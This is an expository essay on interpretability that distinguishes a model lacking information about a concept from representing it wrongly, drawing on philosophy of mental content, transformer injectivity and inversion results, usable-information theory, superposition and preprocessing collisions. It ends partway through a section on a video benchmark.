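# Telling what an AI model cannot represent from what it represents wrongly

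## Four ways a model can miss something

A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable weights. Training sets the weights so that the function turns an input, such as a photograph or a passage of text, into a useful output, such as a label or the next word. The network's mistakes have two broad sources. Either nothing inside it stands for the thing it got wrong, or something does but has the wrong value. These faults need different repairs, but an observer usually can't tell them apart from the output alone. Researchers in the field of interpretability have tools for studying the inner workings of trained networks, and philosophers have argued for decades about what it takes for an inner state to stand for something.

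A network computes in stages called *layers*. Each layer takes in numbers from the one before and outputs new numbers, called its *activations*, which together form an internal state. A *concept* is a property or kind of thing that a model may or may not track, such as red, a London borough, or being tested. A *representation* of a concept is an internal state that varies with the concept and that later computation can use to stand for it. To look for a representation, researchers often train a *probe*, a small classifier that learns from labelled examples to identify the concept from activations. The usual probe is linear, meaning that it compares a weighted sum of the activations with a threshold.

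### One red light, four failures

Consider a driving system made of a camera, a vision network and a planner that decides when to brake. It comes to a signal with a single lamp that shows either red or green, and it drives through on red. (The single lamp matters. On an ordinary signal red sits at the top, and position alone would give the colour away.)

Suppose first that the camera is greyscale and that red and green come out as the same shade. Two scenes that differ only in the colour of the lamp then produce the same pixels, and so the same activations at every layer. This is *lost information*. If $h(x)$ is the internal state for input $x$ and $c(x)$ is the true value of the concept, then $h(x) = h(x')$ even though $c(x) \neq c(x')$. Such a pair of inputs is a *collision*. Collisions also occur in real systems, such as the software that cuts text into units for a language model. The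 network might still guess the colour from moving cross traffic. But when the lamp is the only difference, no later layer can tell the two scenes apart, and more training won't help.

If the system has a colour camera, the pixels differ between red and green lamps. But the network learned to find lanes and obstacles, and no stage of it computes a variable that separates red lamps from green ones. This is an *unformed concept*. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how several fields talk about representation, repeats a classic example from neuroscience. The signals leaving the retina contain information about which object a person is looking at, but further stages must rework them before a linear decoder could read it. The paper adds that a complicated enough decoder could read object identity straight from the retina. Whether a concept counts as unformed therefore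 depends on which readers one allows, and *usable information* is how much a stated class of readers can learn from a state.

In the next version, the network does compute a lamp-colour variable, and a probe reads it perfectly, but the planner gives it no weight. This is an *unused representation*. A probe shows only that the variable is there, so it cannot detect the fault. The test is to intervene by forcing the variable from "green" to "red" and seeing whether the car brakes. Baker and colleagues describe the same possibility in studies of motion perception, where a viewer judges the overall direction of a field of drifting dots. Many states of the nervous system may carry information about the direction of individual dots, but perhaps only some of them contribute to the judgement.

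The last case is *misrepresentation*. The variable exists, the planner relies on it, and it is normally right. But at sunset, with low orange light on the lens, it takes the value "green" in front of a red lamp. The planner then acts as it should for a green light.

| Case | Do red and green give different internal states? | Does a variable track lamp colour? | Does braking depend on it? | Repair |
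|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost information | No | No | – | Change the camera |
| Unformed concept | Yes | No | – | Train the network to pick out lamp colour |
| Unused representation | Yes | Yes | No | Retrain or rewire the planner |
| Misrepresentation | Yes | Yes, but with the wrong value on this input | Yes | Train on more sunsets, or shade the lens |

One kind of failure falls outside the table because nothing is missing. The variable could correctly read "red" and the planner could still respond by accelerating. Baker and colleagues call this misuse. Their example is a person wearing prism glasses who reaches to one side of an object. Information about the object's location is preserved well enough throughout the visual system, but the error is in how that information guides the reach. An examiner who looked only at the colour variable would pass the car as safe.

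The examiner can also make an error, by failing to find a representation that the model has. This is a *missed representation*. A probe for lamp colour might do no better than chance because it read the wrong layer, or because the network stores colour in a form that a weighted sum can't pick up. A failed search can therefore mean that the model lacks the representation or that the search missed it. Brain imaging has the same problem. Baker and colleagues point out that when something can't be decoded from a scan, the activity may have been too localised or too brief for the scanner to detect.

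### Why an error needs a representation

The greyscale system doesn't "think the light is green", and an account of what representing involves explains why. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives three conditions for an internal state R to represent a property P in a task: R carries information about P, the system uses that information to do the task, and R can misrepresent P.

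Their worked example is a puzzle from psychology. A subject sees a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and must decide whether the relation within the first pair (same or different) matches the relation within the second. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables. $B_1$ is 1 if the shapes match, $B_2$ is 1 if the facial expressions match, and the answer is yes when $B_1 = B_2$. If we show the system two smiling faces but set $B_2$ to 0, the value it normally has when the expressions differ, the final answer will be wrong as long as $B_1$ is right.

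That 0 is an error because $B_2$'s value normally corresponds to the faces and the answer depends on that value. If either were false, the 0 would not be an error. The greyscale car has no such state for colour, so although its action is wrong, it has no internal value to correct.

Philosophers of interpretability disagree about whether every representation must be capable of error. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) also makes this a condition of representing. *Representation in large language models* (2025) leaves it out of the criteria, arguing that representation and misrepresentation do not by themselves explain success or failure. The four cases depend only on the claim that every misrepresentation is a representation with a wrong value, which holds on either view.

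A harder problem is that real networks don't come with $B_2$ labelled. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that behaves almost exactly like the algorithm above, except that one pair of differing inputs puts it into the state it normally has for matching ones. We could say that the network runs the algorithm and made a mistake, but we could equally write down a slightly different algorithm, with a variable $B_2^*$ defined to agree with the network on that pair too. Strictly speaking, the network implements the second algorithm, and under that description it made no mistake. Calling the output an error therefore means preferring the less accurate description. Geiger and colleagues offer two possible reasons to prefer it. A larger system around the network may treat the output as an error and push towards correcting it, or the simpler algorithm may predict more.

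### A horse, or a horse-or-cow-at-night

Philosophers call this difficulty the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in a person's head switches on when they see a horse, and one dark night a cow switches it on too. We would naturally say that the person mistook the cow for a horse. The problem is to explain why the state means *horse* and not *horse or cow at night*, since under the second meaning the person made no mistake.

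The problem is acute for theories that explain meaning through correlation. Fred Dretske proposed one in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), in which an inner state represents, roughly, whatever its occurrences depend on in a lawlike way. Fodor's *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984) showed that if correlation alone fixes what a state represents, the state can never be mistaken. The state correlates well with horses but better with horses-or-cows-at-night, because the longer description also covers the night-time cases. If the best correlation fixes the content, the state represents horses-or-cows-at-night, and a cow at night is no longer an error. Any other apparent error can be redescribed in the same way.

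Dretske answered that a state gets its meaning from what it correlates with during a learning period. If a teacher makes sure that only horses set the state off during that period, the state means "horse", and when a cow sets it off later, the state misrepresents the cow as a horse. Fodor objected that no principled line separates learning from what comes later, and that the account leaves no room for innate information that is false. He thought a third objection was decisive. If a cow at night sets the state off after training, one would presumably have set it off during training too, had it wandered by. The state was therefore correlated with the disjunction "horse or cow at night" all along. One could reply that the teacher would have corrected the pupil, but Fodor thought this reply made the content depend on the teacher's intentions, when the theory was meant to explain meaning without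 appealing to anyone's intentions.

Fodor noticed that our intuitions about what a thing represents are firm when the thing has a purpose. If a voltmeter reads zero because its terminals are corroded, we say the reading is wrong, not that it correctly indicates "no voltage or corroded terminals", because we know the meter is for measuring voltage. The diameter of a coin in a pocket varies with both the air temperature and the wearer's body temperature, but a coin isn't for measuring either, so we can't tell which one its diameter represents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports no agreed way to separate the causes that fix a state's content from its other causes without already assuming some notion of meaning.

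Daniel Dennett's *Evolution, Error and Intentionality* (1988) uses a vending machine to illustrate the role of purpose. The machine's coin detector accepts US quarters and, occasionally, a worthless slug. If the machine is shipped to Panama, where the quarter-balboa has the same weight, dimensions and material, and its new owners adopt it to detect quarter-balboas, then accepting a US quarter becomes an error, even though the mechanism hasn't changed. Dennett argues that only the shared intentions of its makers, owners and users make it a detector of one coin rather than the other. Where two readings of a thing's function are equally well supported, he holds that no further fact determines which is correct.

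In the example of the car at sunset, the network's variable goes to "green" for green lamps, and also for red lamps when the sun is low. If the variable's job is to track lamp colour, it misrepresented the red lamp. If it instead represents whatever sets it off, it correctly registered "green, or red under a low sun", and the network has no variable for lamp colour. The network is the same either way, so whether the failure is a misrepresentation or an unformed concept depends on what the variable is for.

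Dretske and Fodor needed that purpose to come from somewhere other than people's intentions, but an engineer can ask whoever labelled the training photographs "red" and "green" what the labels meant. That settles the standard of correctness for a traffic-light classifier, though it doesn't follow that "it misrepresents colour" is always the most useful diagnosis. Suppose all the training photographs showed ordinary three-lamp signals, and the variable tracks whether the top lamp is lit. The buyer, who wanted a colour detector, will say that the network gets colour wrong at single-lamp signals. Someone trying to predict the next accident does better to say that it tracks position and never formed a representation of colour, since that description predicts trouble at single-lamp signals at noon as well as at sunset. Geiger and colleagues tie good explanation to this sort of prediction about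 new inputs, which seems the right way to choose between the two descriptions here.

The purposes of a large language model's internal variables are less clear, because the model is trained to predict text and nobody assigned those variables a function. Anyone who claims that such a model misrepresents something must therefore base the claim on either the variable's role in the rest of the computation or what the examiner wants from it, and should state which.

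### Why a gap can go unreported

A model may show no sign of a gap in what it can represent, just as people don't see a hole in their vision at the blind spot. The eye has no receptors where the optic nerve leaves the retina, which creates a blind spot about six degrees across, wide enough to hold the images of ten full moons side by side. The popular explanation for why people don't see a hole is that the brain "fills in" the gap with whatever surrounds it.

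Dennett (1992), in *Filling in Versus Finding Out*, thought this explanation confused. His example is a room papered with hundreds of identical portraits of Marilyn Monroe. A person who walks in can resolve only the few they look at directly, yet they see a wall of Marilyns, not a few Marilyns among blobs. The brain identifies one or a few, gets no evidence that the rest are different, and in effect labels the whole region "more Marilyns". It surely doesn't paint in hundreds of detailed copies. The blind spot falls inside a region that already has such a label. Because the brain has never received information from that patch of retina, it has developed no "epistemically hungry agencies" that would register the lack of it. Dennett stresses that getting no evidence differs from getting contrary evidence. People who say the brain fills in the blind spot are mistaking its failure to represent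 an absence for the representation of a presence.

The philosopher Patricia Churchland and the neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran replied that the brain does interpolate. They argued from perceptual experiments and neurophysiology that the visual system produces a visual representation of the missing part. This disagreement is about mechanism, and argument alone can't settle it. Dennett had acknowledged as much about a related illusion, in which colour seems to spread across a blank area. He said that only experiment could show whether the brain marks the area point by point or gives it a single label.

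Which account of the eye is right matters less here. If a small coin on a plaid cloth falls in a person's blind spot, then on Dennett's account a general label, "plaid", covers the spot and happens to be false of it. On the rival account, the visual system computes a false patch of plaid for that spot. Neither account includes a state that stands for *no information from here*, so the person notices nothing.

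A model that lacks a representation of something needs a separate representation to register that lack. The greyscale car has no colour variable, and it has no "colour unavailable" variable either unless its design or training produced one. It will still approach the signal and output a decision, perhaps with high confidence. Asking a model what it cannot represent therefore tests whether it also represents its own limits, and a model can have a gap without representing it.

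### Neurons that respond to what isn't there

Networks can represent absences, though, and image classifiers appear to do it often. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept for a given input if adding the concept to that input lowers the neuron's activation. They also show how to build such a neuron. A neuron in an earlier layer that fires for, say, a certain kind of dog's snout is connected to a later neuron with a negative weight. The later neuron also gets positive input from another source, such as a detector for setter-like fur, so it fires for fur without that snout. A very small network, trained to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel, learned this arrangement on its own. Its "no green" output had a positive connection from a channel reacting to red and blue, and a negative one from the channel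 reacting to green.

The main evidence comes from models trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories. For each unit in the last layer of the network's main body, Hesse and colleagues took the 100 images that activated it most and pasted a small patch into a random corner. The patch was either random or one that drove the unit's activation especially low. In the network VGG19, average activation fell from 2.98 to 2.68 with random patches and to 0.94 with suppressing ones. In ResNet-50, it fell from 0.18 to 0.16 and 0.03, respectively. The effect was weaker in a vision transformer, a newer design, where activation fell from −0.14 to −0.18 and −0.24. In the examples they inspected, the suppressing patches often came from closely related classes. For example, a unit important for border collies responded less when parts of a Leonberger appeared.

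Pasting patches shows suppression, but it doesn't show that a model's decisions depend on that suppression. Hesse and colleagues came closer to showing this by training a classifier on skin-lesion photographs in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch and no malignant one did. A standard correction, which penalises the model for treating the patch as evidence of a benign lesion, seemed to work until they put patches on the malignant images instead. The corrected model recognised only 17% of those. It no longer treated a patch as evidence of a benign lesion, but it still treated a missing patch as evidence of a malignant one. Penalising the model for that too raised the figure to 43%, which is still poor. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 77% to 81%, the level of a model trained on unbiased data.

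The definition is broad, since anything that inhibits a neuron counts. In the green-pixel network, the output for "green present" also encoded the absence of red pixels, though red pixels had no bearing on the task. But even this weak kind of absence requires the network to react differently when the concept is present. A network that has lost the information cannot meet the definition, because its activations are the same either way. For example, the car with the greyscale camera could not contain a neuron for "no red light".

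An examiner can also misread these neurons, which encode the absence of a concept. A common way to find out what a neuron does is to collect the images that excite it most, but for these neurons, those are the images without the concept. Someone looking for snout detectors in a classifier could check all of such a neuron's top-scoring images, find no snouts, and wrongly record that the classifier doesn't represent them. Hesse and colleagues recommend also collecting the images that excite the neuron least.

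## What the mathematics says can be lost inside a network

The greyscale camera lost the lamp's colour before the network received anything. A network could also lose information partway through its own computation. In the strict sense, this would be a collision, where two different inputs produce the same internal state. Collisions almost never happen in a language model, even though many of its operations are many-to-one, such as averaging, which gives the same result for many different lists of numbers.

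A language model reads text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Most language models are *decoder-only transformers*. At each layer, they keep one vector (a list of numbers) for every token position. A mechanism called *attention* adds to each vector a weighted average of information from that position and the earlier ones. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's vector at the last position.

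### Why two texts almost never collide

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a theorem about that last vector. Let $r(s;\theta)$ be its value when the model reads the token sequence $s$ with weights $\theta$. Start from random weights and train for any finite number of steps of gradient descent, the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Then, with probability one,

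$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta) \neq r(s';\theta)$$

for all sequences short enough for the model to read. A function that never sends two inputs to the same output is called *injective*.

The proof treats the squared distance between the vectors of two different sequences, $s$ and $s'$, as a function of the weights $\theta$, $D(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$. The sequences have the same vector exactly when $D = 0$. Because a transformer is built from additions, multiplications, exponentials and other smooth operations, $D$ is *real-analytic*, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of *measure zero*, which has no volume, just as a curve on paper has no area.

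One setting of the weights that separates the two sequences is therefore enough to rule out "zero everywhere". If the sequences differ in length or last token, Nikolaou and colleagues switch off everything except the vectors for token identity and position, and give the two endings different vectors. If the sequences differ only before the last token, Nikolaou and colleagues set the attention so that the last position draws almost entirely on the first position where the sequences differ.

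There are finitely many pairs of sequences, so the sets of weights that produce collisions still have measure zero when combined. Random starting weights from, say, a bell curve therefore avoid all collisions with probability one. The probability of a collision stays at zero after every step of gradient descent, because each step is a real-analytic map that is locally reversible outside a set of measure zero. It can stretch and bend a region of possible weights but can't flatten it into a set with no volume.

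Most of the assumptions are mild. The nonlinear function inside each layer must be real-analytic, and it was in all 18 language models that Nikolaou and colleagues surveyed. Setting the vectors of two vocabulary items equal by hand will cause a collision, but random initialisation won't make them equal.

The least realistic assumption is that weights are exact real numbers that change smoothly. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the result to every layer and to other smooth training methods. The extension doesn't cover clipping, which caps large updates, or low-precision training, though both are common. Von Strauss leaves open whether the guarantee holds with either.

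The theorem therefore makes it very unlikely that a network loses information from text that has already been converted to tokens. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension to the model's output, in which any two different prompts almost surely lead to different next-token probabilities. The theorem doesn't determine how large any of these differences are.

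### Running the network backwards

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in six trained models. They collected 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, compared the last vectors of every pair, about five billion pairs, and found no collisions. In the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.62 apart, and the threshold for a collision was 0.000001. The nearest neighbours they inspected were mostly near-identical pieces of code that differed only in blank lines at the end. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten closest prompts and compared 343 billion pairs per model. They again found no collisions, though even this search covered only a tiny sample of the possible prompts.

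Another test used 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, each followed by the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox and a lazy dog. The models predicted "dog" every time, but the last vectors all differed, so each vector still carried information about its passage even though the passage made no difference to the prediction.

If no two prompts share a state, the state should be enough to identify the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues built an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the prompt using the model's weights and the vectors at every position in one layer. The first vector depends only on the first token, so SIPIT tries candidate tokens until one reproduces that vector. It then keeps that token fixed and searches for the second, and so on. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens each, run through the small language model GPT-2, SIPIT recovered every token and took an average of 28 seconds per prompt.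 Trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried a different search on the same model. Their method adjusts an artificial token vector until the model's output matches the target, then finds the nearest real tokens. With 2,000 candidates per position, it recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps, it recovered 97.5%. Most of the failures involved common function words, whose vectors lie close to many others, and the right token was usually near the top of the candidate list. The narrower search had missed information that was present in the hidden states.

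### What a practical reader recovers

Badger (2026), in *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, argues that language models are not strictly invertible because their building blocks are many-to-one. That objection applies to arbitrary input vectors, while the theorem concerns a finite set of token sequences. Badger accepts that on a finite dataset, distinct inputs practically always get distinct outputs.

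The disagreement is over what should count as invertible. Badger proposes that a model qualifies only if someone can find the inverse with a feasible amount of computation, set at about 24 hours on an H100, a data-centre chip. To test this, Badger froze a trained model and trained a second network to reconstruct the whole text from only the final vector at the last position. For a Llama model with about a billion parameters, the second network recovered 34.8% of the tokens in 16-token texts but only 5.3% in 512-token texts. For a smaller transformer trained to predict the next token, recovery at 512 tokens was 5.0%, barely above the 4.7% for the same design with random weights.

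The second network may simply have been bad at extracting information from the vectors. Badger tested this with an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together so that one (the encoder) turns a text into a vector and the other (the decoder) reconstructs the text from it. The original decoder recovered 43.3% of the tokens in 512-token texts. A new decoder, trained from scratch on the frozen encoder's vectors, recovered 33.5%. The method therefore misses some information, but it recovers far more than 5% of the tokens when a model has stored the text for retrieval.

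These results are compatible with SIPIT's perfect scores, because SIPIT has a vector for every position and needs to identify only one unknown token at a time, while Badger's reader must recover a whole text from a single vector. Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that when a probe or an inversion method fails, missing information isn't the reason. That is right for tokenized text in exact arithmetic. It also means that "the model contains no information about this" is almost never literally true of anything in the text, so a claim of absence is useful only if it specifies who or what is doing the reading.

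### Differences that rounding removes

Real computers round numbers, which can erase the difference between two inputs. Suppose part of a network averages the digits it has read. For a zero followed by 20 ones, the average is 20/21, or about 0.9524. With one more 1 at the end, it is 21/22, or about 0.9545. Many AI systems store numbers in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, whose values just below 1 are 1/256 apart. In this format, both averages round to 244/256.

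Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that if one sequence is a copy of another with its last token repeated, and position information fades with distance, a transformer's final vectors for the two sequences get arbitrarily close as the sequences grow. In the language model Gemma 7B, the difference was near the limit of machine precision after about 50 repeated digits. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the vectors apart. Once rounding makes the two vectors identical, the model has lost the information that distinguished the sequences and must predict the same next token for both. The repair is to change the input or the numerical precision.

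*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that this covers only a special case, and proves more general results about when small changes to a decoder-only transformer's input make little difference to its output. Long strings of repeated digits are also rare in the ordinary text that Nikolaou and colleagues sampled, so their search could easily have missed such collisions.

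Some failures on repeated digits are not collisions, though. Barbero and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5, a model from 2024, for the last digit of a long string of ones ending in zero. It began to answer "one" at around 300 digits. Its accuracy improved considerably when they added a warning that the answer was not necessarily a 1 and an instruction to check carefully. The model evidently still had access to the zero but hadn't carried it through to the answer.

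The smallest gap between states determines how much rounding is safe. Von Strauss shows that if the two closest states are a distance $m$ apart, all states stay distinct as long as none moves by $m/2$ or more. Rounding each of a vector's $d$ entries to a grid with spacing $\delta$ moves the vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$, so a spacing below $m/\sqrt{d}$ guarantees no new collisions. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has $d = 4096$, this guarantee requires a spacing below 1/64 of the smallest gap.

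Von Strauss tested this on prompts from a pool of 100,000 texts and found no collisions in bfloat16 or after rounding the saved states to 8 bits per entry. At 4 bits, 1,713 pairs collided in this model, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues had reduced a model's *weights* to 4 bits and found no collisions. Rounding the weights gives a slightly different network, which can still map different inputs to different states, whereas rounding the states themselves removes small differences between them.

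A difference can also survive rounding and still be too small for the rest of the network to use. *TIDE* (2026) examined a Llama model with about a billion parameters on pairs of sentences that differed in a single token. For several kinds of token, the two internal states stayed very close until the last few layers, and for numbers they were close even in the final one. *TIDE* proves that no feed-forward layer (the part of a transformer that processes each position separately), however wide, can separate two states this close without destabilising its response to other inputs. This is because a layer that turns a gap of 0.001 into a gap of 1 must magnify differences a thousandfold, and it will magnify irrelevant differences in the same direction just as much.

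This is an unformed concept, and making the later layers bigger won't fix it. *TIDE* addresses it by supplying each token's identity again at every layer.

### Information that a given reader can use

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives a way to measure what a particular kind of reader can get from a state. Its motivating example is an encrypted message, which contains complete information about the sender's plans in the classical sense, since unlimited computation could decrypt it, but someone who can't break the code learns nothing.

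Let $X$ be the internal state, $Y$ the concept, and $\mathcal{V}$ the set of readers under consideration. A reader $f$ takes a state $x$ and gives a probability $f[x](y)$ to each possible value $y$. Its score is its average surprise, $-\log_2$ of the probability it gave to the true value, so lower is better. The best score available to the class is

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[-\log_2 f[X](Y)\right]$$

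where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over cases and $\inf$ is the lowest value that readers in the class can reach or approach. Usable information is the improvement over the best guess made without seeing the state:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible reader, this quantity equals mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. The injectivity theorem then implies that it is at its maximum for any concept that the token sequence fixes completely. A smaller class of readers can extract much less information.

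Suppose $A$ and $B$ are independent fair coin flips, each 0 or 1. The concept $Y$ is their *exclusive-or* (XOR), which is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. The state contains both flips, so no information about $Y$ is missing. Without seeing the state, the best guess is 50–50, which gives a loss of 1 bit.

Now let the readers be linear. Each computes $z = w_1A + w_2B + c$ and turns it into a probability for $Y = 1$ with the usual S-shaped curve, $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Write $z_{AB}$ for the value of $z$ on each pair of flips. However the reader chooses its weights,

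$$z_{00} + z_{11} = z_{01} + z_{10},$$

since both sides equal $w_1 + w_2 + 2c$. The reader wants $z$ to be low for the matching pairs, on the left, and high for the differing pairs, on the right, but the two sides have the same average, $\bar z$. Because the surprise is a convex function of $z$, replacing the two values on each side with $\bar z$ can't make the average score worse. The reader then gives the same probability in all four cases, and the best such probability is one half, at a cost of 1 bit. The linear reader's usable information is therefore $1 - 1 = 0$ bits.

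A reader with an added product term can compute $A + B - 2AB$, which equals the XOR in all four cases. With $z = k(A + B - 2AB - \tfrac12)$, the surprise in each case is $\log_2(1 + e^{-k/2})$, which approaches zero as $k$ grows. This reader therefore has 1 bit of usable information from the same state.

The result depends on the scoring rule as well as the reader. A linear reader that answers "1" whenever at least one flip is 1 is right in three of the four cases. Its accuracy is 75%, but the information usable by linear readers is zero bits. Zero means only that no linear reader can give better probabilities, on average, than a constant guess.

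For a linear reader, the XOR of the two flips is an unformed concept. If a later layer computes the product $AB$, a linear reader of that layer can recover the full bit. In classical information theory, processing a signal can never increase the information it carries about something else. But processing can increase usable information, and Xu and colleagues argue that useful feature learning does so. The stages of vision after the retina also increase usable information.

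Usable information is also practical to estimate. For a suitably limited class of readers, Xu and colleagues prove bounds on the error of an estimate from $N$ examples, and these bounds typically shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$. Ordinary mutual information is hard to estimate when the state has many dimensions. But measuring usable information, like probing, can't distinguish an unused representation from one that affects the output.

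### When there are more features than room

A network also has to fit the things it could represent into a limited number of dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues studied this in very small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). An input $x$ lists the strengths of several features. The network compresses it to a shorter vector $h = Wx$, then approximates the input as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W$ is the direction the network assigns to one feature. Training penalises errors more heavily for features marked as important.

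When the five features were usually active, the network represented the two most important ones in separate directions in its two dimensions and did not represent the other three. When the features were rarely active, it represented more than two by letting their directions overlap, which is called *superposition*. The overlap causes errors when overlapping features are active together, which is rare.

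The trade-off is easy to work out with two on-or-off features and a single dimension. Let the features be independent, with importances $I_1$ and $I_2$ and probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ of being on, and leave out $b$. If the network ignores the second feature, it makes an error whenever that feature is on, at an average cost of $I_2p_2$. Alternatively, it can store $h = x_1 - x_2$ and read the first feature from positive values and the second from negative ones. This fails only when both are on, because they cancel out, at a cost of $(I_1 + I_2)p_1p_2$. Sharing is better when

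$$p_1 < \frac{I_2}{I_1 + I_2}.$$

If the first feature is nine times as important as the second, the second is worth storing only if the first is active less than 10% of the time. The second feature's own frequency cancels out, so in this calculation rarity alone is no reason to drop it. Rarity does matter in real training, where *TIDE* reports that rare tokens receive so little corrective signal that their vectors end up small and noisy.

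If a feature's column is exactly zero, information about that feature is lost, because changing it does not change $h$. The shared arrangement also loses information, because "both on" and "both off" each give $h = 0$. But these collisions depend on exact values. If the network had learned $h = x_1 - 0.99x_2$, "both on" would give 0.01 and "both off" would give 0. The injectivity theorem guarantees a difference of this kind, but a difference this small is little use to a reader that needs a clear signal. Similarly, when a trained network has almost ignored a feature, an ideal reader could find the remaining trace, but the network's own later layers may not be able to use it.

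Limited dimensions also restrict which answers a simple reader can pick out, even when every item has its own vector. Many search systems turn each document into a vector $v$ and each query into a vector $q$, and return the documents with the highest scores $q \cdot v$. Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, and three documents sit at 1, 2 and 3. A positive query ranks them 3, 2, 1 and a negative one ranks them 1, 2, 3, so no query returns the documents at 1 and 3 without the one at 2.

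The same problem arises in any number of dimensions. By Radon's theorem, any $d + 2$ points in $d$ dimensions can be split into two groups such that some point $p$ is a weighted average of the points in each group. If a query $q$ scored every document in one group above every document in the other, $q \cdot p$ would have to be greater than itself. So no query can return exactly that group as its answers. With 1,000-dimensional vectors, any 1,002 documents include such a group.

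Weller, Boratko and colleagues studied limits of this kind in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (2025). As Badger describes their results, search systems that use one vector per document did far worse than classic search algorithms at matching queries to lists, and fell well short of what is theoretically possible for them. Badger attributes this to how little of each document the vectors retain. That would be a separate fault from the geometric limit, where no single score separates the right set of documents from the rest, even if every document has a distinct vector from which its full text can be recovered. The geometric limit is therefore a case of an unformed concept. More training with vectors of the same length can change which sets can't be retrieved, but can't eliminate them all. Fixing this takes longer vectors, several vectors per document, or a reader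 that does more than compare scores.

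## Gaps in tokenizers, sensors and other preprocessing

The injectivity theorem applies to text that is already in tokens. It doesn't cover *preprocessing*, the earlier step in which software cuts text into tokens or a camera turns a scene into a grid of numbers. The strongest proofs that a model can't represent something come from this step, because preprocessing is usually a short program, and anyone who has it can check exactly what it outputs.

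### The collision test

The test needs two inputs and no interpretability tools.

1. Choose two inputs that differ in the concept and, as far as possible, in nothing else.
2. Run both through the same preprocessing that the deployed system uses, with the same settings.
3. Compare the results number by number, with no tolerance.

If the results are identical, the model receives the same input both times, and no probe, extra training or larger network can tell the two cases apart. (A chatbot that picks its words at random may still give two different answers, but it draws both from the same probabilities.)

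If the results differ, an examiner can conclude much less, because the difference may have nothing to do with the concept, or the network may be unable to use it. A single collision is also limited evidence. A common formula for turning colour into greyscale is $0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B$, where $R$, $G$ and $B$ are a pixel's red, green and blue values from 0 to 255. A bright red lamp (255, 0, 0) and a dimmer green lamp (0, 130, 0) both come out as 76, so they collide. But a bright green lamp (0, 255, 0) comes out as 150, so a car with this camera could learn to go by brightness, and then fail when a green lamp is dirty. The collision proves only that the car can't always tell red from green. To prove that it never can, an examiner needs an argument that covers all the pairs, which usually means reading the code. The examiner also has to include every route into the model. If the car also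 receives signal timings by radio, identical pixels don't prove that the car as a whole can't tell red from green.

Older language systems often gave the model identical input for different rare words. *Refer, Reuse, Reduce*, a 2020 paper on how people refer back to an image during a conversation, used a typical method, building its vocabulary from the training data and replacing every word that occurred there only once with a single "unknown word" token. That left 2,816 vocabulary entries out of 5,793 in the whole dataset, so nearly 3,000 different words became the same token. If "heron" and "walrus" were both among them, "the heron on the left" and "the walrus on the left" would reach the model as the same list of numbers. For a version of the system that could copy words from earlier in the conversation, the researchers kept a separate record of each unknown word's original form, which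 is the right kind of repair because it restores the missing input.

Most current language models do not need an unknown-word token. Land and Bartolo (2024), in *Fishing for Magikarp*, examined many models' tokenizers and found that those of the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families, among others, include a token for every possible byte, the unit in which computers store text. These tokenizers can split a rare word into more tokens instead of marking it as unknown.

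Cleaning up text before tokenizing it can make different inputs identical. Lower-casing merges "Polish" with "polish". NFKC, a form of Unicode normalization, replaces many characters with plainer equivalents and turns "10²" into "102". If a model then works with 102 instead of 100, the error comes from preprocessing, and training the model on arithmetic won't fix it.

Shrinking an image has a similar effect. If the software replaces each block of two by two pixels with its average, a fine checkerboard of pixels with values 0 and 254 becomes a uniform 127, exactly like a plain grey surface. Image encoders attached to language models can lose more at later stages. Video systems can also lose changes over time. If a system keeps one frame per second, a lamp that flashes once a second and is lit at each of those moments gives the same frames as a lamp that stays on.

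### Videos that are noise in every frame

Frame sampling can be wrongly blamed for a video model's failures. *Time Blindness* (Upadhyay, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) introduced SpookyBench, a set of 451 videos in which no single frame shows anything recognizable. In most of them, random black and white dots fill the shape of a word or object, other random dots fill the background, and the two sets of dots move in opposite directions. People can see the word or object while the video plays, but not when they pause it. Six participants identified about 98% of the videos, while every model tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0%.

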